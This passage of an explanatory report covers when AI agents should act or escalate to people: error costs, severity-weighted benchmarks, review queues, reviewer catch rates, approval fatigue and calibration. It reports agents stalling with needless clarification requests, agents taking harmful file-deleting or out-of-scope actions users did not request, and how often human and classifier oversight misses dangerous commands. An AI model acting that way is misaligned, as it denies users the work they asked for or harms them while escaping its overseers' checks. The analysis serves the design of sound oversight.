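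The hardest number to estimate is usually the small probability of a death, such as 1 in 10,000. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, a $4 review is worth its cost when it reduces the chance of a death by more than 1 in 3.55 million. It would take more than 10 million test cases without a death to show that an agent's risk is below that level. Where an error could plausibly kill someone, a rule that always sends certain kinds of cases to a person is therefore easier to defend than a confidence threshold.

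The official value is also a policy choice. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2024 adopted a value for people under 18 that was twice the adult value, up to about $26 million. It withdrew the higher value in February 2026. An agent that used the commission's figures would have become less cautious about children that month, although the risks had not changed.

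### Severity tiers

Many errors have neither a market price nor an official value, but people can often agree on which are worse. A severity-tier scheme sorts errors into a few levels and gives each level a weight. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) use this method in *HALF* to score bias in language models. They give bias a weight of 3 in medicine, law, hiring or mental health, 2 in education, translation or recommendations, and 1 in news summaries or general chatbots. They acknowledge that the tiers are subjective, and that medical translation, for example, would belong in the top tier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, also scores violations by severity.

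The order of the tiers is usually easier to defend than the size of the gaps between them. Sorting errors into tiers does not determine whether a biased medical decision is as bad as three biased summaries or 3,000.

### VoxParity

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) used severity tiers to score voice agents, which handle phone calls and act through tools. The benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency services. In each scenario the caller's words stay the same while the sound changes, and in nearly all of them the right action changes with the sound. For example, a customer tells a utility to schedule a disconnection. In one version, a medical monitor beeps in the background, so the regulator's rules require the agent to put a hold on the account.

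The version with the monitor is a *protective* call, where the sound indicates that the agent should take a step to protect the caller, but the words alone suggest the routine request. The version without the monitor is a *clean* call, where the routine request is right. Mangla tested 28 agents from 11 companies in September 2026.

| | Routine request carried out on protective calls | Needless protective step on clean calls |
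|---|---|---|
| All 28 agents | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading agents | 34% | 18% |
| Pipeline that reads only a transcript | 58% | 15% |
| Human volunteers | 18% | 21% |

All 28 made the first error more often than the second. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because on a protective call the words always point towards the unsafe action. Poor hearing explains only some of the rest. All four leading agents identified the medical monitor when Mangla asked what they could hear, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold. The human figures are a rough reference because they come from about 20 volunteers, who knew that the caller's voice mattered but did not see the written policies.

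The 41% and 12% figures don't account for severity. To include it, Mangla gave each scenario a weight of 10 for life safety, 5 for financial loss or fraud, 4 for duties to vulnerable customers, 2 for privacy or compliance, or 1 for minor service problems. Mangla also gave each outcome a weight of 1 for carrying out the routine request on a protective call, 0.5 for failing to take the right protective step in some other way, 0.2 for a needless protective step, or 0.1 for a clarifying question or handoff. To calculate an agent's risk score, Mangla multiplied the two weights for each call and averaged the results, on a scale where 100 means a life-safety error on every call.

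The severity weight multiplies the cost of a handoff as well as the cost of an error. A wrongful action therefore costs ten times as much as a handoff in every tier, which implies a threshold of 0.9 whether an error could waste a few minutes of the caller's time or endanger their life. In a real call centre, a handoff takes about the same staff time in both cases. If a handoff cost 0.1 in every tier, the cost ratio for life-safety calls would be 100 and the threshold 0.99. Mangla lists the low cost of handing over life-safety calls among the scheme's ambiguities.

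The weight of 10 for life-safety errors also seems too low when converted to money. If a minor service error costs $60, that weight puts a life-safety error at $600, which is the value of avoiding a 1 in 24,000 chance of death under the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. In one of the life-safety scenarios, a carbon-monoxide alarm is chirping while the caller books a furnace technician, and ignoring that alarm surely carries a higher risk of death.

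The systems ranked quite differently on risk score and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean the same order). NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni both had a risk score of 9.0, among the lowest, but on the calls where the sound mattered, Qwen earned 56% of the available credit and Nemotron 16%. Nemotron's risk score was low because it asked for clarification on 73% of protective calls. Mangla argues that scoring systems on risk alone rewards them for failing to act.

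The weights explain this result. An agent that handed over every protective and clean call would score at most 10 on those calls, and 23 of the 28 agents scored above 10 overall. Mangla found that replacing the severity weights with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 did not change the ranking, but counting each handoff as half an error reordered the middle of it. A team that scores agents by severity should therefore choose the penalty for a handoff at least as carefully as the severity tiers.

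The scores also depend on how common protective calls are. If only 1 call in 100 were protective and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 calls would include 41 unsafe actions and 1,188 needless protective steps. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the needless steps would make up most of the weighted total. Ordinary calls would probably trigger fewer needless steps, since Mangla built each clean call as the twin of a protective one.

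The agents did not seem to adjust to the stakes on their own. When they recognised a protective cue, they acted on it in 40% of life-safety calls and 40% of other calls. An operator that wants more caution when lives are at risk has to build it into the instructions or the threshold. Adding a missing rule to the instructions raised the rate of correct actions by 17 percentage points in both models on which Mangla tested this. Nearly all the recordings are synthetic, so the rates on real calls could differ.

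### How weights change the share of work an AI can settle

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested how severity weights affect the amount of work people can leave to a system. They had five AI models answer questions about medical images and used several methods to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They measured the share of answers a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate among those answers at or below 20%, a tolerance they call illustrative.

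It sorted the questions into three harm tiers and weighted the tiers in three ways: equally, 1-2-4 and 1-3-9. The weights apply to both the error rate and the share of work accepted. The table gives results for BICR, a small classifier that estimates correctness from a model's internal states.

| Dataset | Equal weights | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 9 | Accuracy, lowest harm | Accuracy, highest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
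| SLAKE | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 79.3% | 43.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 38.1% | 50.4% |

On SLAKE, the steepest weights roughly halved the share for every method compared. On GMAI-MMBench, they slightly raised most of the shares. The results differ because, as the last two columns show, the models did worst on the most harmful questions in SLAKE but best on the most harmful ones in GMAI-MMBench, which include diagnosing disease and grading its severity. Easy cases are therefore not necessarily harmless.

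The fall on SLAKE overstates how many more answers would need review, because about half of it comes from measuring the work differently and the other half from a stricter threshold. With equal weights, 5.3% of the answers BICR accepted were in the highest tier, compared with 14.9% of all answers. Under the steep weights, the same accepted answers would make up about 27.5% of the weighted work instead of 34.6%.

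All these shares are upper limits, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers they scored. With equal weights, BICR could accept only 6.0% of SLAKE answers with a statistical guarantee for new questions. A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician checked them.

### Asking people

An approver who cannot calculate a price can ask the people responsible, "How many unnecessary escalations would you accept to prevent one such error?" If the answer is *N*, then *W* = (*N* + 1) × *E*, because the escalation that catches the error also costs *E*. For the refund shop, an answer of 14 gives *W* = $60. The doctor in the biopsy example of Vickers and colleagues in effect answered nine.

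People find it easier to choose between two options than to name a number. Suppose the head of refunds would accept 10 needless reviews to stop one wrongful denial, but not 30. If each review costs $4, the denial costs between $44 and $124. Setting C is cheapest throughout that range, so the shop doesn't need a more precise figure.

The weakness of this method is that the answers depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. In surveys, the amount people say they would pay to prevent a harm often changes little when the number of victims rises tenfold. The head of refunds may also answer with the department's budget in mind, which covers the cost of reviews but not customers' losses. Asking reviewers and customers the same question would show how much their answers differ. Ranking errors by harm, as the judges for Lei and colleagues did, avoids numbers, but someone still has to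 convert the ranking into amounts of money.

### Prices implied by current practice

A business may have set a threshold without ever discussing the cost of an error. Under the rule for acting or escalating, a threshold *t* is right only if the cost ratio is 1 / (1 − *t*).

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Implied cost of a wrongful action, with reviews at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | $8 |
| 0.80 | 5 | $20 |
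| 0.90 | 10 | $40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | $80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $400 |

Implied prices help find inconsistencies. If a company's agent issues refunds at 0.95 confidence and closes accounts at 0.90, and a review costs the same for both, the company is treating a wrongly closed account as half as bad as a wrong refund, which probably nobody intended.

The calculation fails if the agent's confidence is inaccurate. Khanmohammadi and colleagues accepted every answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. In 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and method that produced any accepted answers, more than 20% of those answers were wrong. It is better to measure the error rate among cases just above the threshold. If 10% of them are wrong, the implied cost ratio is 10, whatever the agent's nominal threshold.

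In trauma care, there are published tolerances for two kinds of error. An ambulance crew must decide whether to take an injured person to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. *Under-triage* means sending a severely injured person to the ordinary hospital, and *over-triage* means sending someone without severe injuries to the trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons has treated under-triage of up to 5% and over-triage of 25% to 35% as acceptable.

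The two percentages can refer to groups of very different size, so dividing 35 by 5 doesn't show that a missed patient is as bad as seven needless trips. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 injured people are severely injured, and crews miss 5% of them and needlessly take 35% of the other 900 to the trauma centre. The crews then miss 5 patients and make 315 needless trips. Sending nobody would avoid those trips but miss 95 more patients, so the tolerances imply that a miss is worse than about 3 needless trips. Sending everybody would catch the last 5 patients but add 585 needless trips, so a miss is less bad than 117 needless trips. Narrowing that range would require knowing what other triage rules could achieve.

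Hospitals sometimes define over-triage as the share of trauma-centre patients who did not need to be there. Under that definition, a 35% over-triage rate is about 51 needless trips instead of 315. Anyone who borrows a tolerance from another field needs to know what each percentage is a share of.

An organisation's current practice shows only what it does, and its thresholds may be accidental or the result of a tight budget. Robodebt's practice implied a very low price for a wrongful debt.

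### The objection that lives and rights have no price

Many people reject this kind of pricing when the error is a death or the denial of something a person has a right to. They argue that no amount of saved staff time can make up for such a wrong. They also worry that once a wrongful denial has a price, an operator will treat it as an ordinary expense.

The usual reply is that every threshold already implies a price. An agent that decides benefit claims when it is at least 95% confident treats a wrongful denial as no worse than 20 reviews. Leaving that figure unstated makes it harder for others to object to it. Escalating every claim does not avoid the problem either, because reviewers also make mistakes, and people with valid claims wait longer when the queue grows.

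The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it does not show that the implied price is acceptable, or that anyone believes in it. An agency might limit wrongful denials to 1% because it thinks a fair system can allow no more, not because it has put a price on them. The implied price would then change whenever the mix of claims changed, even if the agency's view of wrongful denials stayed the same.

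A price also does not determine who may impose a risk on whom, or make imposing it fair. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. A benefits agency that uses this value to set a threshold saves taxpayers money by putting claimants at risk without their consent.

Some laws leave the operator no choice. British gambling rules, for example, require a company to verify a customer's age before the customer gambles, whatever the check costs. An agent that takes bets by phone should follow that rule without weighing costs. But if it uses the caller's voice to decide when to stop a bet and check, someone still has to choose how childlike a voice must sound to trigger the check. A lower threshold catches more children but also puts more adults through needless checks.

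A price also does not determine what the operator owes a person after a mistake. Moffatt got the money back because British Columbia has a tribunal where a passenger can claim a few hundred dollars without a lawyer. Under Robodebt, people had to prove that the government's figure was wrong. A wrongful denial is worse when the person has no practical way to challenge it, even if it costs the operator less.

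## What an escalation costs and what it buys

The refund shop assumed a cost of $4 for an escalation, just as it assumed $60 for a wrongful action. The $4 covers a reviewer's time but not the customer's wait, any goodwill lost in the handover, or the delay to cases further back in the queue. These omissions, and the shop's assumption that reviewers stop every wrong proposal, make escalation look better than it is.

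### Why the cost rises with volume

At $30 an hour, $4 buys eight minutes of review. Suppose the shop pays for 200 hours of review a month. Setting B's 490 escalations would take 65 of those hours, and setting C's 1,375 would take 183. Setting D would need 507 hours, so its queue would keep growing.

C fits within the 200 hours, but its customers wait far longer than B's. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams that check AI output. The average wait before a review starts is

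load / (1 − load) × variability factor × average review time,

where the load is the share of the team's time that the work takes up. The variability factor is 1 if the standard deviation of review times equals their average, which is the assumption in this table.

| Setting | Load | Average wait | Total waiting added by one more escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 33% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
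| C | 92% | 88 minutes | 19 hours |
| C, with 5% more escalations | 96% | 205 minutes | 95 hours |

The figures in the last column are so large because a new case delays many others when the reviewers have almost no spare time. If each hour of waiting costs the shop $1 in complaints and lost business, one more escalation costs $4.16 at B and about $23 at C. At $23, an escalation is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of being wrong is above 38%. The agent would be wrong on only 14% of the requests that C escalates and B does not.

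C is still cheaper than B with the waiting included, at about $12,000 a month against $14,000, but a setting slightly less cautious than C would be cheaper than both. The shop could also pay $600 for another 20 hours of review. Most of that time would be idle, but it would cut the average wait at C to 40 minutes and save about $1,100 in waiting costs.

Errors that get past a reviewer also add to the queue, because they come back as complaints and corrections. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts cut the average staff time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, including the rework. Customers still wait longer than they would without AI, unless the team would otherwise be busy more than about 76% of the time. This is because most tasks are quick, but an occasional long correction delays every task behind it.

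A long queue also changes how carefully people check. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer for whom every minute spent on one draft delays the rest. The reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. In their illustration, this cut-off rises from 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens. Reviewers therefore approve doubtful drafts they would previously have checked, just when there are more of them. The model assumes rational reviewers, so this result does not depend on anyone being tired or careless.

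### Handovers at Alibaba

The best field evidence on what handovers cost comes from an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent. The agent handled standard requests, which made up about 6% of all chats, and the workers took over when necessary while handling their other chats themselves. The other 345 workers worked without the agent.

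Wang and colleagues analysed 11,069 chats that the agent had started, 65% of which ended up with a human. One monitoring program escalated a chat when the request exceeded the agent's abilities (a *technical* escalation), and another did so when the customer seemed frustrated (an *emotional* escalation). Workers could also step in unprompted. The table compares each group with similar chats that a human handled from start to finish.

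| | Share of chats | Duration | Rating, out of 5 | Customers who came back within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No clear change |

The durations are the published figures, which treat differences in logarithms as percentages. Converted exactly, they are about +21%, +50%, +10% and −48%.

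A technical escalation took the customer some extra time but otherwise worked. The average rating barely changed, although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a drop of up to about 0.18 points. An emotional escalation took one and a half times as long as a human-only chat, left the customer much less satisfied and was less likely to solve the problem. A business that uses one average figure for all escalations would miss this difference.

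Customers also gave low ratings to chats that nobody took over, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the way the agent communicates is the reason. Weighted by each group's share of the chats, ratings fell by about 0.45 points on average, and chats without any escalation account for roughly two-thirds of that fall. So an agent can settle a request correctly and still lose goodwill, and the refund shop may be wrong to assume that a correct action costs nothing.

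An escalation takes some of a worker's attention away from other chats, and the experiment also gives some idea of what that attention is worth. Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves. Customers rated those chats 0.091 points higher than the control group's, and the chats were slightly shorter. The gain is small per chat, but it applies to the 94% of chats that the agent never touched.

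### Why the moment of the handover matters

In emotional escalations, workers took over after roughly seven rounds of messages, judging from the published averages, and by then the customers' mood had worsened. They took over after about three rounds in technical escalations and three or four when they stepped in unprompted. Workers also seemed to put in less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations, and were less likely to offer solutions or follow up on their own initiative, according to a language model that graded the transcripts.

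Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats. Pay may also have mattered. Workers received a quality bonus only for chats outside the agent's remit and a flat amount for each of the others, so they had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer.

However, the experiment doesn't show that earlier handovers would have fixed the problem. Alibaba randomised the workers, so the agent's overall effect on eligible chats, a fall of 0.412 rating points, is well supported. But it did not randomise the type or timing of escalation. To compare the types, Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a control worker's chat that had started similarly, using twelve characteristics, including the topic, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

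The matching deals with the worry that the agent's chats were harder from the outset, but not with what happened afterwards. A chat is in the emotional group because the customer became frustrated along the way, whereas the customer stayed calm in many of the matched chats. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy with a human, so the drop of 0.928 points probably overstates the harm done by the agent and the late handover. The milder result when workers stepped in unprompted has a similar weakness, because the workers chose which chats to take. Also, only about a sixth of the chats have ratings. A cleaner test would randomly vary how soon a human joined chats that a monitoring program had flagged.

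The agent dates from 2024, so 65% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would need help. The effect of timing is less likely to be out of date, and it makes economic sense, since after a long exchange the reviewer has more to read and a customer to calm down. If a handover costs the refund shop $4 at the start of a conversation and $10 after ten messages, the threshold for acting falls from 0.933 to 0.833. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore escalate at the start but act after ten messages.

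Waiting to escalate can help because the agent may learn something. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model at any point while it works. In his simulation each further step has a very small penalty, so the best policy is to carry on unless failure looks almost certain, and to apply the full threshold only at the end. When a customer is waiting, the penalty for each step is larger and the best moment to escalate is earlier.

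### When the human can be wrong

Many methods for setting thresholds leave out reviewers' mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, and describes this as a deliberate simplification. Dropping the assumption changes the threshold, and the rule for setting it then depends on what the reviewer does with the case.

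Suppose the human ignores the agent's proposal and redoes the case, getting it right with probability *q*. Escalating then costs *E* for the review plus (1 − *q*) × *W* for the human's own errors. Acting still costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Escalating is cheaper when

*E* + (1 − *q*) × *W* < (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which rearranges to

*p* < *q* − *E* / *W*.

The threshold is the human's accuracy minus the ratio of the cost of an escalation to the cost of a wrongful action. Shaikh derives this formula for escalation to a stronger model rather than a human. With a human who is right 95% of the time, the refund agent's threshold falls from 0.933 to 0.883, and it never rises above 0.95, however much is at stake. An agent that is 97% sure a $2,000 refund is correct should act, because the human is more likely to be wrong.

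The human's accuracy has to be measured on the cases the agent escalates. Shaikh warns that a constant *q* is unrealistic, since requests that are difficult for the agent are often difficult for the person too. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that sending cases to a human raises accuracy only if the human is more accurate than the model on those cases. They tested this on a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Their formula gave a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%. At setting C, the refund agent would get 69% of its escalated requests right, so a human who is right 90% of the time helps a great deal. At setting E, the agent would get 95% of them right, so the same human would make 1,000 errors where the agent would have made 500.

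More often, the human sees the agent's proposal and approves or rejects it. If the catch rate is *h* and the reviewer never rejects a right proposal, escalating costs *E* plus (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × *W* for the errors that get through. Escalating is cheaper than acting when

1 − *p* > *E* / (*h* × *W*).

The agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the review cost divided by the product of the catch rate and the cost of a wrongful action. Halving the catch rate doubles this threshold, as does doubling the review cost. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a cut-off of the same form for a busy reviewer.

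Each setting's monthly cost also depends on the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Escalate if the chance of error is above | Cost at A | Cost at B | Cost at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% | $30,000 | $13,960 | $10,000 |
| 80% | 8.3% | $30,000 | $17,560 | $15,100 |
| 60% | 11.1% | $30,000 | $21,160 | $20,200 |
| 40% | 16.7% | $30,000 | $24,760 | $25,300 |
| 13.6% | 49% | $30,000 | $29,512 | $32,032 |
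| 5% | Never | $30,000 | $31,060 | $34,225 |

B becomes cheaper than C once the catch rate falls below about 47%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the best setting saves only $488 a month compared with having no reviewers, and C costs more than having none. If the refund shop learns that its reviewers miss half the errors, sending them fewer cases is cheaper than sending more to compensate.

Reviewers can also reject correct proposals. If they do this at a rate *f*, and each such mistake also costs *W*, the agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above (*E* + *f* × *W*) / ((*h* + *f*) × *W*). The same formula covers a reviewer who redoes the case, with *h* = *q* and *f* = 1 − *q*. Even a low rate of needless rejection matters a lot because most escalated proposals are correct. With a catch rate of 44%, the refund agent should escalate above a 15% chance of error if reviewers never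 reject a correct proposal, but above 31% if they reject one in ten correct proposals.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states the rule in terms of the errors that remain after review. It adds that review is never worthwhile when the error rate after review, plus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, is at least 1. For example, a $4 review of a $5 mistake is never worthwhile if a fifth of reviewed cases are still wrong.

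The number of errors stopped depends on escalation recall multiplied by the catch rate, so improving the reviewers can help as much as improving the agent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the US food-assistance programme, with an AI that flags errors and staff who correct them. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target if the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect and staff corrected 80% of those. Swapping the two rates gave the same count. In either case, raising the 60% rate to 100% increased the count to 21.

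### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents, which ask for permission many times a day, show most clearly how low the catch rate can fall. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of the commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them.

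Anthropic's August 2026 study directly compared human approval with the company's own classifier, which approves or blocks commands in auto mode, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

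The classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Putting a person like these testers behind the classifier would therefore add very little, and a calculation that treated the two checks as independent would overstate the benefit.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either side refuses needlessly. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves, and people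 who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

Another experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time stopped about 60% of those that went beyond the task, letting through 96 of 238. The two studies used different actions and set-ups, and there is no single catch rate for human approval.

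Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 10 cents, and 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. Under the rule for imperfect reviewers, the prompt is worth showing if a dangerous command would cost more than about $170 when the developer catches 60% of them, $735 at 13.6%, or $2,000 at 5%. A deleted database costs more than any of these, so even a check that catches only 5% of deletions can be worth its cost, though the other 95% would still go through.

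Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so a user could, for example, approve a script without seeing that it deleted files.

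Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habits, including clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. This is a problem for any company that sets its thresholds from past approvals, because a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from those approvals would wrongly learn to ask less often.

### Do trained reviewers do better?

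Refund reviewers should have some advantages over Anthropic's testers. Reviewing is their job, and they may hear about a mistake later. They also see wrong proposals much more often. At setting C, the agent's proposal is wrong in 31% of the cases that reach reviewers, whereas a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one.

People tend to miss what they rarely find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this in trained radiologists and airport security staff as well as in students in a laboratory. A more cautious setting therefore lowers the catch rate both by making reviewers busier and by making errors a smaller share of the cases they review. At setting E, only 5% of those cases would be wrong.

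If reviewers become unreliable enough as they review more cases, escalating more cases stops fewer errors. If they caught 90% of wrong proposals at setting B but only 40% at C, they would stop 270 errors a month at B and 170 at C. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent and a reviewer who is perfect at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. When that number is 50, the safest policy escalates 72% of the actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer sees everything. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the simulation doesn't show how fast real people tire.

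Evidence from breast-cancer screening suggests that skilled reviewers may not tire in this way. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. Screening detected cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 of the women. The experts' detection rate did not change measurably over as many as 200 cases without a long break, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, and two of them read each woman's images.

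Longer hours do seem to cause harm. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and heavier workloads were associated with more major discrepancies in the readings, especially late in a shift. Both findings can be true, because a reviewer may work well for a couple of hours at a comfortable pace and badly at the end of a long day with a full queue. A refund desk running at 92% of capacity is closer to the second situation.

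The mammogram readers also saw no proposal, but a refund reviewer usually does. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably built trust, as a generally reliable refund agent would. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a similar result for 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

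Other specialists also miss many errors in finished work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, and often left their own rating unchanged after noticing a problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials of scientific peer review. Reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in one trial and an average of 2.6 out of nine in another, and short training helped only a little. Finding mistakes in a research paper is harder than checking a refund against a policy, so reviewers at a refund desk would probably catch a larger share of errors.

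On this evidence, both 13.6% and 100% are poor guesses for trained refund reviewers. Around 50% seems plausible, which makes it hard for the shop to choose between B and C, because they cost about the same at 47%.

### Raising and measuring the catch rate

One remedy is to hide the agent's proposal until the reviewer has decided, which takes longer but removes the pull towards agreeing. Suppose redoing a case costs $8 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, while checking the proposal costs $4 and catches 44% of errors. At setting B, the shop's total monthly cost is then $17,390 if reviewers redo the cases and $24,040 if they check proposals.

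The shop can also choose cases by how much a review is likely to help. Sorting them by the agent's chance of being wrong ignores that reviewers catch some kinds of error more easily than others. If the stakes are equal, review helps more on a request with a 10% chance of an error that reviewers catch 90% of the time than on one with a 15% chance of an error they catch 30% of the time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested this kind of ranking on wrong answers and found that it left less error after review than ranking by risk alone, at every review budget. Most of the gain came from errors with an obvious correction, such as altered numbers. With room to review a fifth of the answers, the new ranking put every error of scope below the cut-off, so a team that ranks cases this way needs another safeguard for the errors that go unreviewed.

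To measure the catch rate, the shop needs cases whose right answer it already knows. Airports project pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was a test. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a rare letter T among Ls, and mixing in 50 extra trials that always contained a T raised the share of the other Ts they found. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. A shop that plants only crude errors, such as a refund for an order that does not exist, would learn little about how well its reviewers catch a misread policy.

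The planted cases should also include correct proposals, because how often reviewers reject those affects the threshold too. With 200 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of about plus or minus 7 percentage points, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from 47%. At $4 each, the 200 reviews cost $800.

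## How well current models judge when to escalate

The rule for deciding whether to act or escalate needs the probability that each proposal is right, which an AI agent usually gets from its own model. To be usable, this estimate needs both calibration and *discrimination*, and a model can have either without the other. Discrimination means that the agent reports lower confidence on the cases it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

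### Calibration and discrimination

The refund agent's five settings split its monthly requests into four groups. It would get 39% of the 490 requests it is least certain about right, 86% of the next 885, 97.7% of the next 2,430 and 99.7% of the remaining 6,195. The table compares three versions of the agent that would make the same refund decisions but report different confidence. Each escalates a request when its reported confidence is below the shop's threshold of 0.933.

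| Reported confidence | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 | $30,000 |
| 95%, 97%, 98% and 99% for the four groups | 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.046 | $30,000 |
| The true share right in each group | 0 | 0.93 | 0.030 | $10,000 |

The *calibration error* is the average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right proposal and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

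An agent that reports 95% confidence on every request and is right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to find the errors. The agent that reports 95% to 99% ranks the requests correctly, but it never escalates either, because all its figures are above the threshold. The shop could fix that agent by *recalibration*, which replaces each reported figure with the share of past requests the agent got right at that figure. Recalibration wouldn't help with an agent that always reports 95%.

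Shaikh also argues that a large calibration error proves there is a problem but a small one does not prove that the confidence is safe to use, so the Brier score is the better target. Shaikh proves that, at the cost-minimising threshold, inaccurate probabilities raise the cost per request by at most the cost of a wrongful action times the average gap between the reported and true probabilities. For the agent that reports 95% to 99%, this limit is 0.042 × $60, or about $2.53 per request, and the actual loss is $2. The limit also holds when the gap varies from case to case, whereas the theorem of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju covers a constant bias.

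Confident errors are the most harmful kind. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failing cases had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A team that tracked only the escalation rate would think the agent had improved.

### The thresholds that models come with

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

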